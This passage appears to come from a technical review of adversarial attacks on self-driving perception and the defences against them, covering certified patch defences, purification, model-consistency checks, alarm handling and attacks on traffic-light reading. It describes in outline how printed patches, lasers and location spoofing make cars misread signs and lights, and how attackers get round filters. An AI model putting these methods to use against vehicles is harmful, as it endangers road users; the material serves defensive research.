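### Traffic signs

Signs are harder to certify than ordinary photographs because the information that matters is often in one small area. A dog is still recognisable with a mask over its ear, but a speed limit sign with a mask over the number could show almost any limit.

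*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 2,000 pictures of German signs. The patch filled 2.4% of the picture, equivalent to a sticker about 9 centimetres across on a 60-centimetre-wide sign that fills the frame. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. For the smaller of the two classifiers, a single mask over the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

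To fix this, they trained the classifier on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masking near the centre. For the larger classifier, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence on fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Without the defence, the normally trained classifier scored 99.2%.

The researchers also attacked the pictures with digital patches, and the defended classifier got 85.7% right. They designed those patches against the classifier without its defence, so a better attack would probably lower accuracy further. But no attack within the stated limits can reduce accuracy on these pictures below 60.0%.

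That figure is an average over 43 kinds of sign, and a team should calculate it separately for each kind. Two masks side by side can hide most of a speed limit's digits, and training can't teach a model to read digits that are covered. The certified accuracy for speed limits may therefore be much lower than for signs with a distinctive shape.

### Object detectors

A sign classifier is useful only if a detector has already found the sign. Certifying the detector is harder, because it can return any number of boxes, which it then adjusts and strips of duplicates. Lébé and colleagues say certified defences for detectors are still at an early stage, and LipSSD itself has no certificate.

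*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), developed against hiding attacks, is still the main method. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image in two, and ObjectSeeker runs the detector on each part with the other blanked out, for a total of 120 extra runs. Some of these masked images leave out the patch entirely, whatever its size or shape. ObjectSeeker then combines the detected boxes and removes duplicates.

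On Pascal VOC, with a patch filling 1% of the image, one version certified 58.9% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 46.7% when it was close and 18.0% when it could be on the object itself. For stickers on a stop sign, the relevant figure is 18.0%. A certificate guarantees only that a box with the right label will overlap some part of the object. AP on clean images fell from 94.3% to 92.9%.

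The certificate doesn't cover appearing attacks, which make the detector report objects that aren't there, and the method may make these attacks easier. ObjectSeeker can keep an object that the detector finds in only a few of the 120 pictures, so an attacker has many chances to get a false stop sign accepted.

Later work has extended double masking. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), for example, applies it to classifiers that give one image several labels but don't draw boxes. When Zheng and colleagues compared defences against one published patch attack, ObjectSeeker's AP was around 70%, while two defences without proofs stayed above 80%. A stronger attack could lower the scores of the two without proofs. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

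### Are certificates too slow and too limited for driving?

Li and colleagues, who developed PBCAT, objected in 2025 that certified methods work only against tiny changes and take too long to run.

The objection about speed was already out of date for classifiers. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the classifier into two parts. In the fastest version, the large first part processes the picture as seven separate strips, of which a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two. Double masking then hides sections of the first part's output instead of sections of the picture, so the first part runs once and only the tiny second part has to run repeatedly.

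On one graphics card, this version processed 189.9 images a second, almost as many as the undefended model's 191.7. The most robust version of PatchCleanser processed 2.1. The extra speed comes with lower accuracy. PatchCURE's certified accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 61.1% for PatchCleanser in the same tests, and its clean accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 83.7% for the undefended model.

The newer papers contain few speed figures. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert, which is about 2.4 seconds each. The times below come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide:

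| Defence | Pictures | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 seconds |
| PatchCURE, fastest version (2023) | ImageNet | 2% | 78.3% | 44.2% | 0.005 seconds |
| CertMask (2025) | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5%, but the voting rule is unproven | Not reported |
| MRCert (2026) | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | About 2.4 seconds to certify |
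| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training (2026) | German traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | Not reported; up to 666 runs |

Speed is still a problem for detectors. ObjectSeeker needed eight graphics cards and other optimisations to process an image in 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough for live video.

A slow classifier can still be useful if it doesn't have to check every frame. Over the last 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, even the version of PatchCleanser that processes 2.1 images a second would classify a sign about four times. However, an attacker can slow the system down with a patch that makes the first-round answers disagree, which triggers the second round of masking. The team should therefore time the worst case as well as clean images.

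The objection about size is stronger, because patterned clothing that covers most of a person is far larger than the patches these certificates cover, and most of the guarantees for detectors fail when there is even a small sticker on the object. For the car in the threat table, certification is most useful in the classifier that identifies a sign after the detector has found it. Certification can't yet guarantee that the detector will find a stop sign with a sticker on it, and it doesn't address the top-ranked threat, a picture that the car mistakes for a stop sign.

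## Filtering or flagging suspicious images

A team can also add defenses around its main model without changing the model itself. Some defenses filter each image before it reaches the model, to destroy whatever the attacker added. Others leave the images unchanged and flag any that look suspicious. Both suit a team that bought its model from a supplier and can't retrain it. But they run on every frame, so small delays and error rates add up quickly.

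### Compression and blur

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Faint adversarial noise is mostly fine detail, so compression removes much of it. Blurring has a similar effect because it replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours.

A printed patch is as large and bold as the lettering on a sign, so a filter strong enough to erase the patch would erase the lettering too. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, pasted patches into photographs and compared several defences. The figures show how often each attack succeeded, and the last column gives the running time as a multiple of the undefended detector's:

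| Defence | Stop sign, ordinary patch | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, square patch | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 37.5% | 58.7% | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 36.0% | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| Smoothing areas with sharp detail | 52.1% | 41.4% | 29.8% | 1.1 |
| SAC, a patch finder | 72.8% | 37.5% | 12.4% | 5.6 |

JPEG compression made almost no difference. Smoothing helped against two of the patches but made the smooth patch more effective. It also lowered mAP on clean images from 56.2% to 47.2%.

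Ma and colleagues tested five filters against DiffSign, the attack that disguises a false traffic sign as street art. Four of them (compression, random noise and two kinds of blur) partly weakened the attack at high strength, but reducing the number of brightness levels did not. The researchers considered all five unfit for real cars because some attacks still got through and a single failure can be serious.

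An attacker who knows about the filter can usually get around it, most simply by preparing the attack as if the filter did nothing. This works because a blur or JPEG filter barely changes the image (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, 2026), so the attacker's gradient is nearly right.

### Tools that search for patches

A patch finder looks for the suspicious area and removes it before the main model sees the image. Ma and colleagues tested three of them against DiffSign:

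| Tool | How it works | DiffSign success rate | Genuine signs still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | A second detector finds patches | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | A model marks suspicious areas and blanks them out | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | A generative model finds areas that don't resemble clean images | 44% | 4% |

NAPGuard did no harm but didn't help either, since DiffSign's average success rate was about 83% with or without it. NutNet scored best against the attack, but only because it removes nearly everything that looks like a sign. With NutNet running, the detector reported false signs about eleven times as often as real ones. Comparing the tools by attack success alone would therefore favour NutNet, even though it leaves the car almost unable to detect signs.

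All three tools rely on some difference between a patch and the rest of the scene. Earlier researchers thought the difference lay in high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Zheng and colleagues found similar amounts of these in natural-looking and ordinary patches. They concluded that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because their pixels follow the same statistical patterns as normal photographs. A text-to-image model produces such pixels because it learned from normal photographs.

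Traffic signs make the problem worse because a genuine stop sign is itself a flat, brightly coloured, artificial pattern in the middle of a street. DiffSign's pictures are so similar to a real one that a patch finder tends to remove both or keep both, as Ma and colleagues found. Changing the tool's threshold only moves it from one error to the other.

SAC has a different weakness. It was designed mainly for square patches with noisy textures and works well on those, but in the first table it had no effect on the stop-sign attacks, whose patches have other shapes or textures.

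Distance also affects how well detectors find patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's AP for finding patches fell from 99.5% on a standard set of pedestrian photographs to between 43% and 58% on high-resolution collections, where objects are often small. Another detector, PAD, sometimes flagged buildings behind pedestrians as patches. Small objects could cause the same problem in driving, since a stop sign is still small in the image when the car has room to brake.

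Ma and colleagues had more success with ContraNet, which checks whether a picture's content matches the model's label. It caught DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, including some whose lettering people might not be able to read. They suggest training sign-recognition models to rely more on the words. An attacker would then have to include readable lettering, and people would be more likely to notice the false sign.

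### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification, the cleaning method mentioned in the section on testing, relies on random noise to drown out the attacker's change, so that a diffusion model redraws the picture without it. The noisy image is

√α × image + √(1 − α) × random noise

where α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. Suppose α is 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where an attacker's budget of 8/255 is about 0.06, so the noise is five times as large. With too little noise, the attacker's change survives. With too much, the model has to guess what was in the picture.

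The best-known version is DiffPure (2022), whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to about 46% when testers used better gradients. Besides the memory problem described earlier, *DiffAttack* (2023) gives two reasons why standard attacks did poorly against such defences, neither of which means that the defence is strong. The attacks' gradients shrank or exploded as they passed back through the many removal steps, and the random noise kept changing the result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites a further test in which DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the random numbers.

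A real attacker wouldn't know the random numbers, so 16.8% is too pessimistic for a system in use. But the two figures differ only because randomness makes a good attack hard to find, and attackers keep finding better attacks.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) showed why purification fails. The purifier is also a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradient to make it produce an image that the classifier mislabels. With correct gradients and several purifications of each image, robust accuracy was below 17.2%. Broad, smooth changes reduced it to about zero. The purifier leaves these changes in because they resemble natural variation in a photograph, much as patch detectors miss natural-looking patches. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies helped against ordinary attacks but not against the smooth ones.

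The number of purifications matters because the attacker may get many tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that a single test underestimates this risk. If an image has a 10% chance of fooling the system each time, the chance that it works at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A car's camera takes ten frames of a poster in a third of a second as it passes. These repeated frames mainly help an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign.

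Purification also doesn't restore the original picture. Liu and Wei measured an average distance from the clean image of 1.1 for attacked images and 3.6 for purified ones, so purification had changed the pictures more than the attacker had. That may not matter for telling a cat from a truck, but it could change a digit on a speed limit sign, just as the diffusion enhancer described earlier altered lettering.

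Newer purifiers adjust an image step by step to make it more likely under the diffusion model. *TARO* describes one with a robust accuracy of 88.3% on CIFAR-10 against an attack that used an approximate gradient. It scored 71.1% against a different attack that used the full gradient, tested on only 128 images. A version that also learns what attackers' changes look like scored 87.5% in that same test, and 90.1% against DiffBreak's smooth changes on 64 images. These results are much better than DiffPure's, but they come from the purifier's own developers, just as DiffPure's 70.6% came from its developers. All of them are for tiny photographs, and the step-by-step adjustment delays the processing of every image.

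### Comparing the answers of two models

A check can also ignore the pixels and look for contradictions between models. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation model, which traces the outline of each object. Many self-driving systems already run both. Two findings match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap by at least a set amount, such as 50%. The consistency score for the image simplifies to

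2 × number of matches ÷ (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model)

If the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation model finds 8, and 6 match, the score is (2 × 6) ÷ (10 + 8), or 0.67. The system raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. It raised false alarms on clean images with a threshold of 0.75 and missed attacks with a threshold of 0.2.

Researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving photographs, with attack noise of up to 16/255 over the whole image. They measured the chance that a random attacked image scores lower than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50%. The best pairs reached 99.9%, and every pair exceeded 85%. Surprisingly, the best pairs were models with similar designs. An attack on one model usually damaged the other as well, but the two then falsely detected different objects in different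 places.

An attacker can try to make both models wrong in the same way. In one comparison, this raised the average score of attacked images from 0.1 or less to 0.52, still well below the 0.91 of clean images. Even against the strongest version of this attack, the check separated attacked from clean images 95% of the time.

Those attacks disrupted the whole scene, whereas a sticker on a stop sign affects one object. Suppose the segmentation model finds 20 objects and the detector finds all of them except the stop sign. The score is 38 ÷ 39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for clean images. With only one other object in the scene, the score would be 0.67. Chen and colleagues did catch a printed stop-sign attack from a moving test car, at 20 and 25 metres, although the system only logged the alert. A team that cares about signs should compare the two models' answers for each sign,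 so that agreement on other objects doesn't mask a disagreement about a sign.

The check is unlikely to help against the top-ranked threat, because if both models detect a false stop sign, their outputs match. One of Chen and colleagues' best pairs is Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. In Ma and colleagues' tests, DiffSign fooled Faster R-CNN 99.9% of the time and Mask R-CNN 100% of the time.

### Generating new detectors for every frame

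AdROD, a defence developed by Wu and colleagues, also looks for disagreement, but among detectors that it generates anew for each frame. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns random numbers into small adjustments to an ordinary detector, producing ten variants. Each variant receives the image with its pixels shuffled within small blocks, in an order that only that variant has been trained to process. Because the numbers are random, an attacker who has studied the hypernetwork still can't predict which ten detectors the car will use next.

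A patch that hides a sign from some variants will probably not hide it from all of them. AdROD therefore keeps all high-confidence detections and the low-confidence ones on which the variants disagree most, then combines these with the ordinary detector's results.

Running ten detectors is slow, so AdROD has a second mode that waits for a trigger. A tracker follows each object, and if one vanishes abruptly for three frames, AdROD generates detectors one at a time until one finds it again. These are the speeds on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots:

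| Mode | Frames per second | Distance travelled per frame at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.9 | 0.2 m |
| Always on | 5.4 | 2.5 m |
| Triggered, during an attack | 13.9 | 1.0 m |
| Triggered, no attack | 68.7 | 0.2 m |

In the digital tests, the always-on mode cut the success rate of the ordinary stop-sign patch from 72.8% to 19.5% and that of the square patch on people from 58.7% to 8.8%. A detector adversarially trained on stop-sign patches did about as well on stop signs (19.0%) but failed on people, where the patch succeeded 64.6% of the time.

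In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a real stop sign, the undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with AdROD always on and 5.8% with the trigger. A harder test used footage a third party recorded from a car at 20 km/h, with a wide-angle camera that made the sign look smaller. In that test, AdROD reduced one patch's success rate from 75.9% to 31.0% when always on and 34.5% with the trigger.

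A car can still stop at a sign that its vision system misses in a third of frames. In a simulator, a car with either mode stopped at the attacked sign in every run at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the triggered mode occasionally missed the sign because fewer frames showed it before the patch took effect. The always-on mode never missed it, even when the researchers slowed its perception to five frames a second. But 40 km/h is only 25 mph, and stopping gets harder as speed rises.

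Wu and colleagues also attacked AdROD using knowledge of its design. The attack's success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%, but the attack may have been weak. When they prepared patches against ten generated detectors instead of two, which should have represented the defence better, the patches became less effective, even against the undefended detector. This suggests the search for a good patch had stalled, so an attack with a better search might succeed more often.

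AdROD doesn't address false objects, and its rule of keeping uncertain detections could make it more likely to accept a false stop sign. The triggered mode also works only if the ordinary detector has found the real sign at least once before the patch hides it.

### Spending more computation on each image

Vision-language models can use extra computation to reason in words before they answer. OpenAI researchers found that this helped models resist many text attacks but helped little with images. Attacks on their o1-v model succeeded 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of computation they showed.

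In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model somewhat robust. They compared three related models, one with no adversarial training, one with a little, and one with a lot. The attacker tried to force a wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. To defend against this, they added a sentence to the prompt that described the image correctly and told the model to trust the description over the image. They increased computation by repeating that sentence.

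With a large budget of 64/255, the attack on the untrained model needed 6 steps without the sentence and 7 with five repetitions of it. On the heavily trained model, it needed 25 steps without the sentence and 63 with it. The sentence clearly helped the lightly trained model only at a smaller budget of 16/255, where it raised the number of steps from 19 to 27.

This experiment supports the argument but isn't a usable defence, because the prompt contained the answer. Nobody can tell a car in advance that the light is red. A second experiment was closer to real use. The models classified 200 attacked photographs, with and without written reasoning:

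| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The last two models had to choose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so only the gains are comparable. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the two adversarially trained models as statistically significant. The difference is less clear-cut than this suggests, because LLaVA got 13 more photographs right and FARE-LLaVA 19. Among the three related models, adversarial training raised scores more than reasoning did. LLaVA with reasoning still scored well below FARE-LLaVA without it.

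Written reasoning is too slow for a car's braking decisions. It suits a monitoring service, which can spend several seconds on an uploaded photograph, if the model's image encoder has already been adversarially trained.

### How many false alarms a camera produces

A check that wrongly flags one clean image in a thousand sounds reliable. At 30 frames per second, it produces

30 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 108 false alarms an hour

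At 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 raises a false alarm every 33 seconds. If a car meets a real attack once in 1,000 hours of driving, its detector will raise 108,000 false alarms for each real attack. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one frame in a million.

Few published tests can show that a check is this good. Even if a check raised no alarms on 1,000 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 324 false alarms an hour. To measure the rate properly, a team needs many hours of ordinary driving video, including night, rain and streets full of advertisements.

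Waiting for several flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. At 30 mph, the car would travel only 1.3 metres while waiting for three frames. If errors were independent, three false flags in a row would occur about once in 9,000 hours. But an odd billboard stays in view for many frames and can be flagged in all of them. The true false-alarm rate will be somewhere between these two extremes, so the team has to measure it as well.

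It also helps to ignore alarms that can't affect the car's next action. A suspicious patch on a shop window doesn't matter if the detector reports no sign, light or obstacle there.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

An alarm needs a planned response, and slamming on the brakes is usually the wrong one. It puts the traffic behind at risk, and it lets anyone who can trigger the alarm stop the car. The response should start with something cheap and become stronger only if the doubt remains:

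1. **Ask another source.** The system can run a slower check, look through a second camera or consult the map. AdROD's triggered mode works like this, so a false alarm costs it only some computation. The source has to be able to answer the question. Radar can confirm that a van is ahead, but it can't read a sign or see the colour of a light.
2. **Slow down gently.** On a dry road, with a one-second reaction time, going from 30 to 20 mph cuts the stopping distance from about 26 metres to 14. It also gives the camera more frames before the car has to decide. Until the doubt is resolved, the car should act on the reading that is less dangerous if wrong, for example red when two models disagree between red and green.
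3. **Hand over.** A human driver needs time to take in the scene, so the car should already be slowing when it asks. A car without a driver needs a remote operator or a safe place to stop.

If AdROD can't find a vanished object again, it issues a warning and then switches off its extra detectors to save computation. The warning may result from a successful attack or a false trigger. Since the system can't distinguish between the two, the car should treat the warning as unresolved and slow down.

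The operator should also record where each alarm happened. A single alarm on a street is probably an error, but if dozens of cars raise alarms at the same wall, someone should inspect it.

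## Reading signal lights and other indicators reliably

Most of the defences so far help a model find a hidden object or reject a false one. But a car can detect a traffic light correctly and still misread its colour, and so drive through a red light.

### Why state is a problem of its own

A car has to judge a light's colour from very few pixels. Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025), in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, labelled 33,044 images from a research car's cameras, and most of the lights in them are about four pixels wide. They started labelling each light as soon as its colour was recognisable, usually when it was two to four pixels wide. For the main camera, that is about 130 metres away. The car can't wait for a much better view, because braking gently from 50 km/h takes 96 metres.

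Signal lights also change, so a remembered green light may be wrong a few seconds later. Commercial cars that remember a stop sign until they have passed it don't have this problem, because the sign stays the same.

The two possible errors also differ in harm. A car that reads red as green may drive into crossing traffic. One that reads green as red stops for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision but usually does less damage. Suppose the first error is 1,000 times as harmful as the second. Going is then the better choice only if the chance of red, multiplied by 1,000, is smaller than the chance of green:

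P(green) > 1,000 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 99.9%

A program that picks the likelier colour would go at 51%.

### Printed patches below the light

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), working in Karlsruhe, Germany, tested whether a printed patch could flip the state a detector reports for a traffic light. An attacker can't easily put stickers on the light itself, so they placed the patch below it, where people often attach posters to the pole. They had full knowledge of the detector, and each patch had to work on many different images.

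The researchers began by testing their patches on two families of detector, YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, using four public collections of traffic-light photographs. In all four collections, the patches made the detectors read red lights as green. The collection with only four classes of light was the easiest to attack, while the others had between 7 and 20. In two of the collections, the detector also missed some lights or found lights on the patch itself. A patch designed to make red arrows read as green also made the detector misread other green arrows. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. The paper gives examples but no success rates, so readers cannot compare the patches' strength with that of other attacks.

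The next target was a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks, photographed from 2 to 10 metres away. The smallest patch, 45 centimetres wide, stopped suppressing the red light as the distance grew. Patches of 60 and 75 centimetres worked about equally well. One patch flipped red to green on the computer, but its printed version only suppressed the red and did not produce green.

Finally, the researchers put patches under fixed traffic lights in a closed test area and had a research car drive itself past them. The car used ATLAS, a complete traffic-light system that Polley and colleagues built. ATLAS runs two detectors on images from different cameras, matches their detections to a map, and combines recent readings to determine the light's colour. In earlier tests without attacks, the car had driven itself around Karlsruhe for 230 minutes, and the safety driver never had to correct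 its response to a light.

This system was much harder to attack than a detector alone. It filtered out fake lights created by attacks, and it marked lights that attacks hid as "unknown", which ATLAS treats as red. Where several lights applied to the car's lane, attacking one had no effect because the reading from an untouched light overrode it.

At junctions with a single light, the patches slightly lowered the system's confidence under a bright, clear sky but never flipped the colour it detected. Under an overcast sky, they sometimes flipped the colour, but not consistently.

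The effect also depended on distance. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the system reliably mistook red for green at "medium distances", where the car kept its speed instead of braking. Closer than 7 metres, the system sometimes detected the correct colour and then got it wrong again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Closer than 2 metres, it always detected red, but by then the car could only stop past the line, inside the junction.

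These distances seem inconsistent. The paper says the car was between 1 and 7 metres from the light during the tests, yet it describes flips at medium distances and a change in behaviour below 7 metres, so the range over which the attack works is unclear. But recovering at 7 metres is too late for most cars. By the stopping-distance formula given earlier, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a car on a dry road can stop within 7 metres only from about 31 km/h or less.

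The attackers also knew the detector's weights and prepared the patches on pictures of the same three lights, which are advantages a stranger would lack. But they tried to fool the detector about only one light at a time, so the tests don't show what would happen with a patch under every light at a junction.

### Lasers aimed at the camera or the lamp

Earlier attacks on signal reading used lasers. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) exploited the camera's rolling shutter. A laser pulse colours only the lines the sensor is recording when it arrives, leaving a stripe across an otherwise normal picture. A green stripe across a red light may cause the model to classify it as green.

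| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on photographs | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Five real cameras, standing still | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| From the roadside, at a moving car | 42.1% (16 of 38 drives) | 18.0% (9 of 50 drives) |

The first two rows suggest that the dangerous flip is harder to cause, but the third suggests the opposite. The third row counts whole drives, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. A team shouldn't rely on red being the more robust colour.

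In the roadside test, a person with a telescope kept the laser on the camera from 40 to 80 metres away while the car drove at up to 20 km/h. This worked in nearly nine out of ten drives. In a separate test, the laser was mounted inside the car, so aiming was not a problem, and the longest flips lasted more than a second. Yan and colleagues then replayed their best results in a driving simulator, where the car ran a red light in one case and stopped in the middle of a junction in another. They did not test the effect on a real car's driving.

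Yan and colleagues also proposed a fix inside the camera. If the sensor records its lines in a random order, the stripe breaks up into faint lines scattered over the whole image. They tested this only in simulation, and it would need new sensors.

Two years later, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues shone the laser into the traffic light instead, so that it didn't have to follow a moving camera. In older lights, the reflector behind the bulb scatters the laser light and makes an unlit lamp appear to be on. *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) reports that the attack fooled one colour classifier in 86% of frames when the light was red and 100% when it was green.

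In that test, the camera moved indoors at 2.6 km/h. The researchers expect a daylight attack to need a stronger laser. They tested only traffic lights with bulbs, not the LED lights that are replacing them. Results also varied by classifier. Autoware's never classified a lit red light as green, though it sometimes reported a red arrow. When the traffic light was off, as in a power cut, a green laser made all three classifiers report green.

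*Blinded by the beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a laser attack on object detection that needs no constant adjustment, and a defence that runs in real time. The pulsed-light attack on HDR cameras could plausibly affect signal lights too, but Domeke and colleagues' test on a parked car used a speed limit sign, a pedestrian and a traffic cone as targets. They also point out that ordinary LED flicker can make an HDR camera record a lamp inconsistently, so some missing or dark readings will occur without an attacker, and the system has to tolerate them.

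### Checking a colour against other evidence

No single check stops all of these attacks. The entries below combine the test results with reasoning about how each attack works.

| Check | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Expected position from a map | False lights elsewhere in the scene | A flip on the real light, or an error in the car's own position |
| Agreement between lights | A patch or laser on one light | An attack on all of them, or a stripe across the image |
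| Agreement between cameras | A laser that reaches only one lens | Anything done to the light itself |
| Agreement over time | Flips lasting a few frames | Flips that outlast the time window |
| Radio signal from the junction | Patches and lasers | False messages, and junctions with no transmitter |
| Radar and lidar | Driving into traffic they can detect | A flip at an apparently empty junction |

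ATLAS matches the lights it detects to lights on a map. It draws a line from the camera through each detected light and measures how far the line passes from each light on the map. It then chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total distance and rejects any pair more than 2 metres apart. Matching all the lights together helps when the car's estimated position is slightly wrong, because the error shifts every line in the same direction. Pairing each detection separately with its nearest light could match it to a light for the adjacent lane.

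The check fails if someone can falsify the car's position. *Fooling Perception via Location* (Tang, Shen and Chen, 2021) demonstrated this in simulation on Apollo, which then looked for the light in the wrong part of the image. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Yuan Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists running a red light as the consequence. In ATLAS, a large position error should leave the light unmatched, and the car would stop. The danger is an error that happens to line up a neighbouring lane's green light with the expected position of the car's own light.

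When several lights control the same movement, ATLAS uses the reading with the highest confidence. That worked against a single patch, but one false green could override several true reds if its confidence were higher. Yan and colleagues' laser once made a green light read as red with a confidence of 0.97. A safer rule is to treat any lasting disagreement between the lights as "unknown". Even this fails against the laser's stripe, which can cross the whole image and cover every light at the same height.

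A second camera would expose the stripe if the laser reached only one lens. The beam spreads with distance, so it may hit both cameras if they are mounted close together. Two cameras also give little protection against a patch if both feed the same detector, as they do in ATLAS.

Counting the lit lamps within a single light is a useful check. Shining a laser into the housing usually leaves two lit at once, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest as a warning sign. The check has to allow for local practice, since German lights show red and yellow together just before green. Red and green together on a plain three-lamp light should always count as "unknown". The check doesn't work on a light that is switched off, because the laser then produces the only lit lamp.

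A system can also check the order in which a light changes colour. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which estimates the probability of each state partly from how likely it is to follow the previous one. An unlikely change therefore needs stronger evidence. The system also handles flashing lights and lights that are briefly out of view.

Checking the order of signal phases is better at catching the less harmful error, a green light misread as red. A jump from green straight to red is suspicious because yellow should come in between. In the United States, a working light changes straight from red to green, so this check would not flag a red light misread as green. In Germany, a red-and-yellow phase comes before green, so its absence would reveal the error if the camera had the light in view at the time.

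Some junctions broadcast the state of their lights by radio. ATLAS stores each junction's identifiers in its map so that it can link the broadcast to the right light, although Polley and colleagues ignored these messages when measuring its accuracy. They describe such transmitters as still rare. The broadcast is only as trustworthy as the equipment that sends it, and researchers have broken into traffic-signal controllers. A cautious design would let a "red" message overrule a green reading from the camera, but never let a "green" message overrule a red reading.

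*Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* noted in 2011 that the state of a standard traffic light can only be perceived visually. Radar and lidar can't read the light, but they can detect a lorry crossing the junction, which is a good reason to doubt a camera's reading of green.

### A vote over nine readings

ATLAS keeps the last nine readings of each light from both cameras. It weights each reading by the detector's confidence multiplied by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over three seconds. It halves the weight if the detector reports a different arrow from the one on the map. It then chooses the colour with the largest total weight.

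Suppose a red light turns green, every reading has a confidence of 0.8, and the two cameras together supply one reading every 25 milliseconds. Each new green reading pushes the oldest red one out:

| Green readings so far | Total weight for red | Total weight for green | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.96 | 0 | Red |
| 3 | 4.58 | 2.38 | Red |
| 4 | 3.80 | 3.16 | Red |
| 5 | 3.03 | 3.93 | Green |

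The system switches to green on the fifth green reading, up to 125 milliseconds after the light changes. It can switch sooner if the new readings have higher confidence than the old ones. Polley and colleagues found that switching took three to five readings, with an average delay of 103 milliseconds. Capturing and processing the image takes another 81 milliseconds, for a total of 184. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 2.5 metres in that time. During the longest delay they recorded, 381 milliseconds, it would travel 5.1 metres.

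The same vote limits the effect of an attack that flips readings only occasionally. If an attack flips each reading independently with a probability of 20%, it flips at least five out of nine only 2% of the time. With a probability of 70%, it does so 90% of the time, so voting helps a strong attack. Even the weak attack has about a 35% chance of producing at least one false green in five seconds of video, which contain 22 separate sets of nine readings.

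Real attacks are rarely so random. Nine readings cover only about a fifth of a second, while Yan and colleagues' longest flips lasted more than one second and a patch stays in place all day. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a flickering lamp designed to produce stable misreadings across many frames. The lamp targets signs, but equally stable misreadings of signals would defeat a short vote.

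A longer voting window would resist longer flips, but it would also delay the detection of every real change. The window has to be longer than two seconds to outvote a one-second flip, so the car would detect a real red light more than a second late. At 30 miles per hour, it would travel over 13 metres in that time.

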